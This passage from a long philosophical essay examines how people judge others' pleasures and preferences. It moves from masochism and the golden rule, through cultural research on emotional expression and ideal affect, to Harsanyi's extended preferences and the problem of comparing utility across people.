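Klein's theory predicts that people will like these experiences best just short of their limit. In an earlier study in Mexico and the United States, Rozin and a colleague gave people who liked chilli a series of increasingly hot crackers. Many preferred the level just below the one they found unpleasant or refused to try. In 2013, Rozin and colleagues asked 66 of the online participants whether, for example, their favourite roller coaster was the scariest they could put up with. Of those who answered, 59 per cent agreed, as did 82 per cent of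 those who strongly liked roller coasters. For painful massage, the figures were only 24 and 29 per cent. The low figures for massage are awkward for Klein because deep-tissue massage is one of his standard examples of a pleasure that most people have felt. He could reply that many people enjoy a massage for what it does to their muscles and only tolerate the pain, but that would leave him with fewer ordinary examples.

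Studt (2025), in *Enjoyably Horrifying*, thinks the puzzle about horror films comes from classing emotions as pleasant or unpleasant in themselves. He proposes instead to class them by whether the person evaluates something as attractive (good for her interests) or aversive (bad for them). This may explain why a horror fan seeks out fear. But knowing that the whip attracts Dana doesn't settle her experienced utility, which depends on how the hour feels to her.

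### "Imagine that you like pain"

Ann might try to correct her mistake by imagining that she likes pain and then imagining the whip. This gives the right answer about Dana, but Ann has to know already that Dana enjoys the whipping before she can decide to imagine liking it, and that is what she wanted to find out. If Dana told her, she learned it from Dana's report rather than from imagining the whip. Imagining it may make Dana's pleasure more vivid to Ann, but it is not evidence that the pleasure exists.

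The instruction is also too crude. If Ann imagines liking pain in general, she will expect Dana to enjoy toothache. To do better, she has to know which pains Dana likes, how strong they should be and whom she trusts to inflict them. If Dana, like many chilli eaters, most enjoys a level just below the one she can't stand, someone who knows all her tastes but not her limit can make a pleasant experience horrible by pressing slightly too hard. Dana and her partner therefore have good reason to discuss her limits beforehand. Klein thinks such conversations are essential to consent and also help the partner learn where those limits are.

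Even if Ann knows all this, she still has to choose between the three accounts. The easiest way to imagine liking a whipping is to replace the bad feeling with a good one. That would be wrong if Dana enjoys the fact that it hurts, and badly wrong if she hates every minute and is proud of herself afterwards.

Imagination can still help once Ann has the basic facts. If Dana says that being whipped is like pressing a bruise, and Ann used to enjoy pressing her bruises, Ann can infer things that Dana didn't mention. Ann enjoyed it partly because she could stop, so she may guess that Dana would hate to lose that control. This guess is reasonable because Dana picked the comparison. If Ann had picked it herself, she would still have been projecting her own experience onto Dana, using her bruises instead of her dislike of whips. The guess could also be wrong, since some people enjoy BDSM because somebody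 else is in charge.

### The masochist and the golden rule

A masochist who projects makes the opposite mistake. If Dana assumes that Ann would enjoy what she enjoys, she may arrange for Ann to be whipped. Pearce describes a masochist who is aroused by a video of someone being hurt without consent. He argues that the viewer's pleasure leads him to imagine the victim's experience as partly enjoyable when it is simply terrible. This would be an error if the viewer judged the victim's pleasure by his own. But he may be aroused and still know that the victim is suffering, just as the sociopath who runs Ben's restaurant knows what Ben likes without sharing his tastes.

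Masochism is also an old objection to the golden rule, which is to treat others as you would like them to treat you. George Bernard Shaw advised people not to follow the rule, because "their tastes may not be the same." Queensborough Community College's *Not Golden* argues that it would justify a masochist in causing pain. Instead, it recommends a principle based on Kant, that people should act as they would want everyone to act towards everyone else. This does not obviously help, because a masochist who believed that everybody shared her tastes could want everyone to whip everyone. She needs to learn that other people's tastes differ from hers.

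The objection also applies to people who aren't masochists, since someone who wants his friends to be brutally honest with him can do plenty of harm by being brutally honest with them. Real masochists are also a weaker example than the imaginary one. Dana wants a particular person to whip her, at a time she has chosen and after a talk about what she likes. If she treated Ann exactly as she wants to be treated, she would first ask Ann what she likes.

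The usual reply, which the philosopher Marcus Singer made in 1963, is that the rule concerns the standards people apply to one another, not their particular desires. Dana wants other people to take account of her wishes, so she should take account of Ann's. If Ann doesn't want to be whipped, the rule read this way forbids Dana to whip her, even though Dana would like to be whipped in her place.

The philosopher Harry Gensler adds that a person should ask how she is willing to be treated in the same situation as the other person. If that situation includes Ann's tastes, Dana has to imagine hating the whip. Dana can probably do this better than Ann can imagine liking it, because Dana hates most other pains and can remember them. But she must first know that Ann would hate the whip. Gensler's own procedure has a person find out how an action would affect others before she imagines herself in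 their place.

The reply saves the golden rule as a moral principle by giving up the idea that people can use it to learn what others want. Once Dana knows Ann's wishes, the rule gives her a reason to respect them, but she has to learn them some other way. The reply also treats Ann's wishes as what matters, so it offers no guidance when what a person wishes for is not what would feel best to them.

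Even then, Dana is still projecting to some extent, because she assumes that Ann, like her, wants people to respect her wishes. This is much safer than assuming that Ann likes whips, but it can be wrong. If Ann is tired of making decisions and wants her friends to choose the restaurant, Dana will annoy her by asking what she would prefer.

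## Cultural differences in what is shown, felt and wanted

Dana's tastes differ from those of most people around her. Other differences are between whole groups, so an outsider can misread everyone in a group in the same way. Suppose Ann throws a surprise party for Kenji, a colleague who grew up in Japan, and he gives a small smile and thanks her quietly. He may be delighted but think it rude to show it openly. He may enjoy surprise parties less than Ann would. Or he may be as excited as she hoped but not particularly want to feel excited.

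If he was delighted, Ann should throw the same party next year and expect the same small smile. If he didn't enjoy it, she should find out what he does enjoy. If he was excited but would rather have been calm, a quiet dinner would be better, even if she had read his feelings perfectly.

### Showing

Display rules are people's beliefs about which emotions they should show in a given situation. Most people have some, such as not laughing at a funeral, but the rules differ between groups. East Asians are more inclined than Westerners to think it inappropriate to express happiness in many social situations. If Kenji's family thinks so, his small smile may express as much happiness as Ann's broad grin.

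Display rules are also part of the psychologist Paul Ekman's influential theory of emotion. Ekman argued that happiness, sadness, fear, disgust, anger and surprise exist in all cultures, and that people everywhere recognise the faces that go with them. *When You're Smiling* explains that, in this approach, each emotion has a typical set of facial movements, and departures from it come from display rules, attempts to control the emotion and other effects of culture. If that is right, Ann can read Kenji much as she reads her own friends once she has learned his display rules.

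Researchers usually test emotion recognition by showing people photographs of posed faces and asking them to pick the matching word from a list. Elfenbein and Ambady (2002), in *On the universality and cultural specificity of emotion recognition*, combined many such studies. They found that people everywhere recognised emotions better than chance, but did best with members of their own national, ethnic or regional group. *Basic emotion method used on non-Western samples*, a page of notes to Lisa Feldman Barrett's book *How Emotions Are Made*, reports that the analysis covered 87 articles and more than 22,000 people, and that observers chose the expected emotion just under 80 per cent of the time for faces from their own culture and 68 per cent of the time for other faces. Guessing among six words would be right about 17 per cent of the time.

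Laukka and Elfenbein, in *Cross-Cultural Emotion Recognition and In-Group Advantage in Vocal Expression*, found a similar in-group advantage in 37 studies of the voice. The psychology magazine In-Mind compares the differences to regional accents, which make a speaker harder for outsiders to follow but aren't a separate language. Part of the gap could come from how the studies were designed. Researchers designed many of the original studies to show that recognition is universal, and if the American photographs in a study happen to be clearer than the Japanese ones, Americans will seem especially good at reading Americans. To rule this out, both groups have to judge both sets of faces.

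Elfenbein and Ambady also found that the advantage was smaller between groups with more contact, which suggests that people can learn to read another group's expressions. Majority members judged minority members less accurately than minority members judged them. If Kenji is one of few Japanese people in Ann's town, he has probably had far more practice with faces like hers than she has had with faces like his.

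### The dispute over universal expressions

These experiments test what observers think a posed face means, not how often an angry person makes an angry face. The recent review *From seeing to showing* says the field has paid more attention to how people perceive expressions than how they produce them. The format may also help observers, who can reach the expected word by ruling out the others. Westerners choose that word about 85 per cent of the time, according to an article on Lisa Feldman Barrett's website, but Barrett argues that small changes to the task make the evidence for universal expressions disappear.

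*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the research and challenged the common assumption that an observer can readily tell what someone feels from their facial movements. That assumption holds only if people usually make the matching face when they feel an emotion and rarely make it when they don't. Northeastern University's *Do not rely on facial expressions for how people are feeling* reports one of their findings, that adults in urban cultures scowled, on average, 30 per cent of the times they were angry. An observer who relied on scowls would therefore miss most of their anger, and could also mistake concentration for anger, because people scowl when they are concentrating too.

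Even people whose job is to convey emotion do it in varied ways. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios that covered 13 kinds of emotion. The actors used moderately consistent and distinctive facial expressions only for fear, happiness and surprise. Observers also judged the photographs differently when they could read the scenario. The actors were pretending, so these results are only indirect evidence of how people express emotions they actually feel.

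On the other side, Cowen and Keltner (2020), in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, studied ordinary video outside the laboratory. *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (Cowen and Prasad, 2021) describes the method. Untrained raters marked which of 28 expressions they saw in video clips, and the researchers trained a neural network to label faces as the raters did. They ran it on three million public videos from mobile phones and used another network to label the occasion, such as a wedding or a football match, from the title, description and pictures. Because the faces themselves might have influenced that second network, the team repeated the analysis on another three million videos, using only the text to label the occasions.

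The videos came from 144 countries, which the team grouped into 12 regions. Sixteen expressions were associated with particular occasions in similar ways around the world. Faces that the raters would call awed were more common in videos of fireworks, amused ones in videos of practical jokes, and triumphant ones in videos of sporting events. By the team's measure, 70 per cent of the associations in each region were shared across the world. The team also found that neighbouring regions resembled each other more than distant ones did.

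Nobody asked the people in the videos what they felt. Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game* also points out that the raters were English speakers in India, so the network learned to label everyone's faces the way one group does. People who know they are being filmed at a wedding may smile because the occasion calls for it.

The 70 per cent figure measures how alike the regions are, not how strongly a face goes with an occasion. Suppose that in every region people look awed in 12 per cent of fireworks videos and 4 per cent of others. The regions would agree perfectly, yet 88 per cent of the fireworks videos would have no awed face in them. Barrett's 30 per cent and Cowen's 70 per cent can therefore both be right. The two camps are also closer than they sound, since Scientific American reports that researchers in Ekman's camp accept considerable variation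 around the standard expressions. Barrett's evidence matters more for Ann, who has one smile from one man to go on. Cowen's evidence suggests that she doesn't have to learn to read Japanese faces from scratch.

*Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (Brooks, Kim and colleagues, 2024) fills some of the gaps in earlier work. In the study, 5,833 people in six countries copied expressions from photographs and rated, in their own languages, what each expression conveyed. This method avoids relying on one group's labels, and it yielded 28 distinct dimensions of meaning, compared with Ekman's six emotions. But like the earlier work, the study measured what people take faces to mean.

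*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* comes closer to what Ann needs, because the researchers showed people in North America, Europe and Japan the same 2,185 videos, filmed their faces and asked them how they felt. The average facial reaction to a video predicted the average feeling very well. Facial movements largely meant the same thing in all three places, but many Japanese expressions were subtler. Individuals varied a great deal, partly because they felt different things about the same video. The averages work so well because they cancel out this variation, which Ann can't do when she is reading only Kenji.

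Some emotions may have no distinctive facial expression. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* gives jealousy, envy and regret as examples, and rejects the older view that an emotion can count as evolved only if it has a universal expression. If Kenji was quiet at the party because he regretted that an old friend wasn't there, even perfect knowledge of his display rules would not have revealed that regret.

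### Feeling

Groups can also differ in how much they enjoy the same thing. Sims, Koopmann-Holm and colleagues (2018) found that Asian Americans responded less favourably than European Americans to physicians who focused on excitement rather than calm. In other experiments, Americans were more inclined than Japanese participants to savour a good feeling, so the same good news might please an American for longer.

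Knowing the local display rules doesn't correct for this. Ann needs to know how people like Kenji respond to parties, just as she had to learn from people who grew up eating chillies how a curry tastes to them. If she considers only the display rules, she may make a new mistake and assume that every quiet guest is secretly thrilled.

She has some reason to suspect first that the smile differs, rather than the feeling. In the experiment with the 2,185 videos, the subtler Japanese expressions largely had the same meanings as the livelier ones elsewhere. In surveys, European Americans and East Asians also differ only slightly in how often they report feeling excited or calm. But those surveys cover a typical week, and two groups could be equally happy over a week and still feel differently about surprise parties.

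### Wanting

The surveys come from the psychologist Jeanne Tsai's research on what she calls ideal affect, the feelings people would like to have, as opposed to actual affect, the feelings they do have. Participants rate from 1 to 5 how much they feel "excited", "calm", "dull" and so on in a typical week, and then how much they would ideally like to feel each one.

Tsai, Knutson and Fung (2006), in *Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation*, proposed that culture shapes the feelings people want to have (ideal affect) more than the feelings they actually have (actual affect). American culture encourages people to change their surroundings to suit themselves, and excitement helps them act. East Asian cultures encourage people to adjust to others, and calm helps them pay attention to others. Consistent with this, European Americans in the study valued excitement more, and calm less, than Hong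 Kong Chinese, although the groups did not differ reliably in how excited or calm they actually felt. Tsai, Miao and colleagues (2007) then used a survey and three experiments to trace the difference to people's goals when they deal with others.

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pooled 124 datasets covering more than 31,000 people. In each of the three cultural groups compared, people on average wanted more pleasant and fewer unpleasant feelings than they had. The table gives the gaps between European Americans and East Asians in standard deviations, adjusted for differences in how groups use rating scales.

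| Kind of feeling | Gap in how much people want it | Gap in how much they feel it |
|---|---|---|
| Excitement and the like | 0.32, European Americans higher | 0.08, not reliable |
| Calm and the like | 0.15, European Americans higher | 0.08, East Asians higher |
| Fear and the like | 0.22, East Asians higher | 0.04, not reliable |
| Dullness and the like | 0.51, East Asians higher | 0.18, East Asians higher |

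Neither group wanted to feel dull or afraid, but East Asians rejected these feelings less strongly. In every row, the groups differed more in what they wanted to feel than in what they felt, as Tsai's theory predicts.

European Americans now want calm more than East Asians do, which contradicts the theory's other prediction. Tsai and colleagues suggest that Americans changed, and list the attacks of September 2001, financial crises and social media among the possible causes. European Americans' ratings of how calm they would like to be rose by about 0.009 points a year on the five-point scale, or less than a fifth of a point in 20 years. But the difference in this trend between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance. In the datasets that Tsai's own team collected, European Americans and East Asians wanted calm equally. An observer who learned in 2006 that East Asians value calm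 more than Americans do should probably stop assuming this.

Suppose Ann correctly judges that Kenji's pleasure at the party was +6 on the scale from −10 to +10, and that a quiet dinner would also have been +6. She concludes that he has no preference between them, but he would choose the dinner because he wants to be calm and the party made him excited. Ann overlooked the kind of pleasure he wanted. What people want to feel can also change how much they enjoy things. Chim, Hogan and colleagues (2018) found that valuing calm increases people's enjoyment of calming amusement park rides and exercise, compared with exciting ones. If the same is true of Kenji, he would also have enjoyed the dinner more than the party, and part of what looked like a difference in wanting would be a difference in feeling.

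Some people are wary of happiness, which psychologists call aversion to happiness. They may believe that happiness brings misfortune, that it makes someone a worse person, or that showing or pursuing it harms oneself and others. In Taoism, things tend to turn into their opposites, and Chinese participants who saw graphs of happiness over a lifetime were more likely than Americans to expect a reversal. There is an Iranian saying that "laughing loudly wakes up sadness", and the West has similar proverbs. A group of 185 students at the University of Derby in England averaged 11.6 on a questionnaire about fear of happiness, scored from 0 to 36.

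Suppose Leila laughs until she cries at a dinner, and Ann correctly sees that she is having a wonderful time, but Leila would still have preferred a quieter evening. If Leila expects sorrow to follow, she may value pleasure exactly as Ann does, and Ann could disagree with her prediction. If Leila instead thinks that great happiness makes people worse, her preference doesn't depend on a prediction, and her pleasure at the dinner is a poor guide to what she values, however accurately Ann judges it.

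### Group averages as evidence about one person

If groups differ, a group's average is a better starting guess about one of its members than the average for all humanity. How much better depends on the size of the gap compared with the variation inside each group. On average, European Americans want excitement more than East Asians do, by 0.32 standard deviations. If the ratings in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen European American will want excitement more than a randomly chosen East Asian does only 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the groups were the same.

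In the curry example, people's ratings had a variance of 16, so always guessing the overall average gave a mean squared error of 16. If people fell into two equally large groups whose averages differed by 0.32 standard deviations, guessing each person's group average would cut the error to 15.6. The remaining error comes from variation within the groups, so knowing the group averages more precisely would not reduce it.

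Ann's choice of group also matters. Tsai and colleagues found that South Koreans wanted excitement more than Japanese people did by 0.85 standard deviations, well over twice the gap between European Americans and East Asians as a whole. The South Korean average was close to the European American one. "East Asian" would therefore be a poor label for predicting what a visitor from Seoul wants, and "Japanese" would be a better one for Kenji. East Asian Americans were even harder to classify, because they resembled European Americans in most of the student samples but showed a mixed pattern among adults from the wider community.

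Kenji also belongs to groups unrelated to Japan, such as his age group. In all three cultural groups, older people wanted excitement less, by about 0.006 points on the five-point scale for each year of age. Over 40 years, that is roughly 0.3 standard deviations, about the same as the gap between European Americans and East Asians. If Kenji is 65 and Ann is 25, his age is about as useful as that cultural gap for guessing how much he wants excitement.

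What Ann learns about Kenji himself should soon outweigh all of this. Say that people in his group vary in how much they enjoy parties with a variance of 12, and that his honest rating of any one party varies around his usual enjoyment with a variance of 4. After *n* ratings, the weight she should still give to the group average is

4 / (4 + 12*n*).

An observer's starting average makes up a quarter of the estimate after one rating and a tenth after three. Two observers who started with averages of +2 and +6 would be one point apart after hearing one rating from Kenji, and 0.4 points apart after hearing three.

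## Comparing the strength of different people's preferences

Suppose Ann is planning an evening with two friends, Ira and Jill, and has to choose between a concert and a curry. She wants to do the most good for them in total. She has worked out a cardinal scale for each friend's preferences from the gambles they would accept.

| Utility | Concert | Curry |
|---|---|---|
| Ira | 3 | 1 |
| Jill | 0 | 1 |
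| Total | 3 | 2 |

The total is higher for the concert, but Ann chose the size of Jill's unit arbitrarily. If she triples Jill's numbers, they fit Jill's choices just as well, but the curry now has the higher total, with 4 against 3 for the concert.

Ira gains two of his units if they go to the concert, and Jill gains one of hers if they eat curry. Ann needs to know whether one of Jill's units is worth more than two of Ira's, and she can't find this out from their choices.

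Some moral theories need a different comparison. Utilitarians add up gains and losses, so they don't mind where each scale starts. Harsanyi contrasts them with Rawls, whose principle looks to the worst-off person and so requires comparisons of how well off people are, not of how much they gain. On the numbers in the table, this principle favours the curry, because Jill gets 0 at the concert and nobody gets less than 1 from the curry. If Ann adds 5 to both of Jill's numbers, Ira becomes the worst off either way, and the principle favours the concert. (Rawls later identified the worst off by their share of "primary goods", such as income and liberties, which avoids the problem.)

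### What observation leaves open

Economists once freely compared the strength of different people's preferences. *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* describes how Arthur Pigou and others argued that a dollar is worth less to a rich man than to a poor one, so that a progressive income tax raises total satisfaction. Lionel Robbins objected in 1932 that nobody can observe this difference. A person can introspect only on her own mind, and no test of behaviour measures one person's satisfaction against another's. Even if every man cares less about each extra dollar as he gets richer, the rich man may always have got more satisfaction from money than the poor man.

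Harsanyi replied that such judgements can be meaningful even though they are easily mistaken. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), he defended them with two principles of inductive logic. If two people are alike in everything an observer can check, she has no reason to think that one gets more satisfaction than the other from the same things. If they differ in some respect, such as sex, but she has no evidence that the difference affects satisfaction, that assumption is still unwarranted, though less odd.

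These principles would help Ann if Ira and Jill were alike. But they want different things, and whatever made Jill prefer curry may also have made her feel everything more strongly.

*Are interpersonal comparisons of utility indeterminate?* accepts that even the best evidence leaves these comparisons open, and likens the problem to W. V. Quine's about translating an unknown language. An observer can still settle a comparison without being arbitrary, for example by assuming that an observable sign, perhaps a brain signal, goes with the same amount of utility in everyone. Robbins would then be right that observation alone can't settle comparisons, but they would still be possible. Rossi, in *Two Platitudes About Interpersonal Comparisons*, also treats whether observation can settle comparisons and whether they are possible as separate questions.

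### Harsanyi's argument

Harsanyi's solution starts from empathy. The observer imagines herself in the target's situation with the target's tastes, upbringing and values. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, contrasts this with an earlier proposal by the economist William Vickrey, whose observer imagines having other people's incomes but keeps her own preferences. Ann would judge Jill's curry by her own taste under Vickrey's method, but by Jill's taste under Harsanyi's. Harsanyi's method is therefore a kind of perspective-taking rather than projection.

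An observer who can imagine being someone else, with that person's tastes, can also have extended preferences, which are preferences between being one person in one situation and being another person in another. Ann might prefer being Jill eating curry, with Jill's tastes, to being Ira eating curry, with Ira's tastes. Such a preference ranks two people's situations on one scale, which Ira's and Jill's own preferences can't do.

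So far, the scale is only Ann's. To make it everyone's, Harsanyi relies on the similarity postulate, his assumption that people alike in all relevant causal respects would respond alike. Let *Rⱼ* list everything about Jill's genes, education and experience that explains her tastes, and let *A* be her situation. Then Harsanyi writes her utility as

*Uⱼ*(*A*) = *V*(*A*, *Rⱼ*),

where *V* represents the psychological laws that turn situations and personal characteristics into utilities. Because *R* accounts for every difference between people, *V* is the same for all of them. If Ann and Carl disagree about how much Jill would enjoy the curry, at least one of them has the laws wrong.

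Finally, the observer needs what Harsanyi called conversion ratios to express everyone's utility in a common unit. She can get these from lotteries over who she will be. Suppose Ann imagines becoming Ira with probability *p* and Jill otherwise, with that person's tastes. She then considers whether she would rather find the two of them at the concert or eating curry. If *q* is the number of Ira's units in one of Jill's, she is indifferent when

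2*p* = *q*(1 − *p*).

If that happens at *p* = 0.6, then *q* = 1.2 / 0.4 = 3. Ann should triple Jill's numbers and choose the curry.

Harsanyi also built a moral theory on these lotteries. He held that a moral judgement is the choice a person would make if she had an equal chance of being anyone, and concluded that she would maximise average utility. Mongin points out that the argument takes two steps that are not logically required, from impartiality to not knowing who one will be, and from not knowing to equal probabilities. Ann needs neither step to find *q*, because she can choose *p* herself.

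Harsanyi added a principle of acceptance, under which an observer must define each person's interests by that person's own preferences. If Jill likes curry at least as much as the concert, everyone must rank being Jill with the curry at least as high as being Jill at the concert. Even if Ann would hate the curry, she must not count it as a loss to Jill. However, the principle only covers options for the same person, so *q* could still be 1 or 3. Ann can therefore accept all of Ira's and Jill's preferences and still not know where to take them.

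### Causes and objects of preference

Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, argues that the psychological laws can't provide the common scale. He gives the example of a person whose preferences between comfort, *c*, and excitement, *e*, depend on her age, *t*:

*U*(*c*, *e*; *t*) = (*t*/100) log *c* + (1 − *t*/100) log *e*.

With 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement, and natural logarithms, *U* is 3.81 when she is 30 and 3.93 when she is 60. Her age is a cause of her preferences, and the function only represents what she prefers at each age, so the increase doesn't mean that she would like to be older. If we divide the function by *t*/100, then at each age it still ranks every combination of comfort and excitement in the same order as before, but its value falls from 12.70 at 30 to 6.55 at 60.

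Harsanyi's *V* can be rescaled in the same way if it represents preferences. An observer could triple *V* for everyone with Jill's genes and history, leave it unchanged for everyone with Ira's, and still predict the same preferences. Ann could therefore rescale Jill's numbers as she likes, even with a complete psychology of preference.

The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm suggested a way to make people's preferences agree. If two people seem to have different preferences, something must have caused the difference, so Kolm would include that cause in the options they are choosing between. Broome thinks this fails, and uses himself as an example. He prefers being an academic with an academic's values to being a financial adviser with a financial adviser's values, because he cares about adding to knowledge. He knows he wouldn't care about it as a financial adviser, but he does now, and thinking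 about what caused his values doesn't free him from them. He expects a financial adviser to have the opposite preference.

Broome finds a second argument in Harsanyi's work. If Ann or Carl took on all of Jill's characteristics, nothing of the original person would be left, so Jill's life would be exactly as good for either of them as it is for Jill. If people prefer whatever is better for them, Ann and Carl must have the same extended preferences. Broome accepts all of this except the assumption that people prefer what is better for them. Jill's life can't be better than Ira's just because Ann prefers it. And if Ann's preference doesn't make it better, she and Carl may weigh the goods in the two lives differently without either being irrational or misinformed.

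In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) acknowledge that Harsanyi sometimes seems to have meant felt satisfaction by "utility". Broome's objection doesn't apply to utility in this sense. If *V* measures how satisfied people feel, Ann can't triple it for Jill alone, just as she can't convert only Jill's height from metres to feet and then compare it with Ira's. But *V* then measures experienced utility, which Ann can no longer find from gambles alone.

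### Observers who disagree

If observers' extended preferences differ, the method gives different answers to different people. Mongin argues that Harsanyi needs these preferences to be the same but doesn't defend this requirement, and that without it each observer gets her own utilitarian formula. Suppose that Carl imagines the same lotteries as Ann but is indifferent at *p* = 1/3, which makes *q* = 1. Carl and Ann both accept their friends' rankings and follow Harsanyi's procedure, but he takes Ira and Jill to the concert and she takes them for a curry.

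This matters less if the observers only need to agree on what to do. The curry is better whenever *q* is above 2, so observers who put it at 2.5, 3 and 6 would all choose the curry. But Ann and Carl still disagree, and a rule for combining their views is hard to find. Greaves and Lederman show in a companion paper, *Aggregating extended preferences*, that such rules face a problem like the one Arrow proved for voting. They recommend dropping Arrow's condition that the group's ranking of two options must depend only on how its members rank those two.

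### Whether anyone can prefer to be someone else

In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, Adler (2014) doubts that empathy can produce extended preferences. Some attributes are essential to who a person is, so an observer can't imagine having different ones and still being herself. In *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, Gandjour (2024) describes Adler's example of an observer born in 1980 who has to compare a life in the first century BC with one in the sixteenth century AD, neither of which she could have lived.

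Adler's other objection is that a person may prefer one life to another for reasons that have nothing to do with well-being. Suppose five people earn $20,000, $40,000, $60,000, $80,000 and $100,000. An observer who cares equally about everyone may not mind which of the five she is, because everyone's income stays the same either way. Her indifference doesn't show that the poorest is as well off as the richest.

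Adler therefore replaces empathy with sympathy. Ann ranks Jill's possible evenings out of concern for Jill, without having to imagine being her, and compares Jill with Ira by judging which of them is better off. Adler expects sympathetic observers to differ, and derives comparisons from many of them instead of from one shared ranking.

Greaves and Lederman think the original idea makes sense. They compare it to a case described by the philosopher John Perry, who saw that somebody in a supermarket was spilling sugar before he realised that he was the one spilling it. He already believed that someone was making a mess, and then he learned which person he was. If people can have beliefs about which person they are, they can have preferences about it too. They can also prefer an alternative they think is impossible. A woman who knows she will never recover from an illness can still prefer to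 be well. Similarly, Adler's observer can prefer the sixteenth-century life to the ancient one even though she could have had neither. Greaves and Lederman count only self-interested preferences, which excludes the preference of the observer who doesn't mind being poor.

They also object to Adler's replacement. Ann's judgement that Jill is better off than Ira is a belief, and that belief can't be what makes Jill better off. This is a serious problem for a theory that explains well-being by preferences. It is less serious for Ann, who only wants to judge correctly, but she still needs evidence for her judgement.

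### Why extended preferences do not save the preference theory

The preference theory of well-being holds that one thing is better for a person than another if she would prefer it when rational and fully informed. Greaves and Lederman accept that extended preferences make sense, but argue that this theory can't use them to compare people. They borrow two characters from Broome: Olga, who prefers being an academic to being a banker, and Neil, who prefers the reverse. Suppose that Neil has an offer from a pleasanter university than Olga does, but she has an offer from a pleasanter bank. Their extended preferences might then be as follows.

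| Place | Olga's ranking | Neil's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Being Neil as an academic | Being Olga as a banker |
| 2 | Being Olga as an academic | Being Neil as a banker |
| 3 | Being Olga as a banker | Being Neil as an academic |
| 4 | Being Neil as a banker | Being Olga as an academic |

If everyone agrees that one life is preferable to another, a preference theory should imply that it is better. Neil and Olga agree that Neil as an academic is better off than Olga as an academic. Olga is better off as an academic than as a banker, because she prefers academic life. Both agree that Olga as a banker is better off than Neil as a banker. And Neil is better off as a banker than as an academic, because he prefers banking. The ranking is therefore circular, since it implies that Neil as an academic is better off than Neil as an academic.

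The principle of acceptance would prevent this, because it would require Olga to rank being Neil as a banker above being Neil as an academic, as Neil does. But Greaves and Lederman see no reason why she must. She might think so little of a banker's desires that, if she had them, she would rather they went unfulfilled. It isn't irrational for her to prefer being Neil as an academic.

A defender of the theory could let Olga disagree with Neil about his life, but a ranking based on her view would no longer respect Neil's own preferences. The defender could instead say that the preferences of rational, fully informed people never conflict with the facts about who is better off. Olga would then have to accept Neil's ranking of his own lives. But whenever two such people disagreed about whether it is better to be Olga or Neil, there would be no fact about whether Olga or Neil was better off. In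 a country of millions, somebody will usually disagree. If one rational person thinks education is bad for people, nobody can say that a life with more of it is better, other things being equal.

To avoid this, the defender could require rational preferences to match the facts exactly, so that all rational people have the same preferences. The theory would then explain who is better off by what rational people prefer, but define rational people as those who prefer what is better. Greaves and Lederman compare this to saying that 1 + 1 = 2 because a rational person believes it, and then defining a rational person as someone who is right about mathematics.

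They think some comparisons are obviously true, so they don't conclude that comparisons are impossible. Instead, they suggest two other approaches for preference theorists. One compares people by how high each person's situation ranks in that person's own preferences. The other treats strength of desire as a basic fact, as people seem to do when they say that one child wants an extra scoop of ice cream more than another does.

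### The zero-one rule

Daniel Hausman had already examined the first approach in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995). Counting places in a ranking doesn't work, because the number of options below the curry depends on how finely one divides them. He argued that someone who takes the preference theory literally can compare people only by the zero-one rule, which gives 0 to the worst thing in a person's whole ranking and 1 to the best.

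Suppose Ira's original scale runs from −7 to 13 and Jill's from −1 to 4. Ira's range is 20, so his gain of 2 from the concert becomes 2/20 = 0.1. Jill's range is 5, so her gain of 1 from the curry becomes 1/5 = 0.2. Jill's rescaled gain is larger, so Ann should choose the curry. If Ann first triples Jill's numbers, the gain becomes 3 and the range 15, so the rescaled gain is still 0.2.

Others had defended the rule because giving everyone the same range seemed fair, but Hausman's argument doesn't depend on fairness. When Jill and Ira are each at the bottom of their own rankings, their preferences are satisfied as little as they can be. If well-being is only preference satisfaction, neither can be worse off than the other.

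But the rule has strange results. Suppose Ira reads a novel and imagines a life better than any he had thought of before, which he would rate at 33. His range is now 40, so his gain from the concert falls from 0.1 to 0.05. His level of well-being at the concert falls from (3 + 7)/20 = 0.5 to 10/40 = 0.25, though he may enjoy the music as much as ever. Hausman doesn't recommend that Ann use the rule. He concludes that well-being is not preference satisfaction.

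In a 1996 reply to Hausman, also titled *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Weintraub argues that he fails to show that the zero-one rule is the only option. She also questions his premise that a theory of well-being is untenable if it doesn't permit ethically acceptable comparisons, because this would count against other plausible theories too. Someone who treats strength of desire as a basic fact can also reject the rule, since Jill may dread the worst thing on her scale more than Ira dreads the worst on his. But anyone who takes this view has to explain how we could find out whether Jill's dread is stronger.

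Broome (1998), in *Extended preferences*, reaches a conclusion close to Hausman's. He argues that people can compare well-being, but not from preferences alone, so information about well-being must come from somewhere else. Broome and Hausman make a good case that an observer who knows only what people prefer can't compare their well-being, but they don't show that preferences are all an observer can know.

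### Simulation as evidence of strength

Goldman's *Simulation and interpersonal utility* (1995) proposes simulation as one possible source of the information needed for these comparisons. According to Rossi's *Simulation theory and interpersonal utility comparisons reconsidered* (2014), Goldman claims both that people ordinarily compare one another's utility by simulation and that simulation is reliable for this purpose. People could ordinarily make comparisons this way even if the method is unreliable.

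Simulation does supply a common unit. When Ann imagines being Ira at the concert and then being Jill with her curry, she has two reactions of her own and can tell which is stronger. But Ira and Jill may not feel things as strongly as she does. Suppose Ira's feelings are about as strong as Ann's, but Jill feels everything three times as strongly. If Ann simulates Jill's tastes perfectly but assumes Jill's feelings are only as strong as her own, she will estimate that Ira gains 2 from the concert and Jill gains 1 from the curry, when Jill really gains 3. Ann will choose the concert, and nothing in Jill's choices will reveal the mistake.

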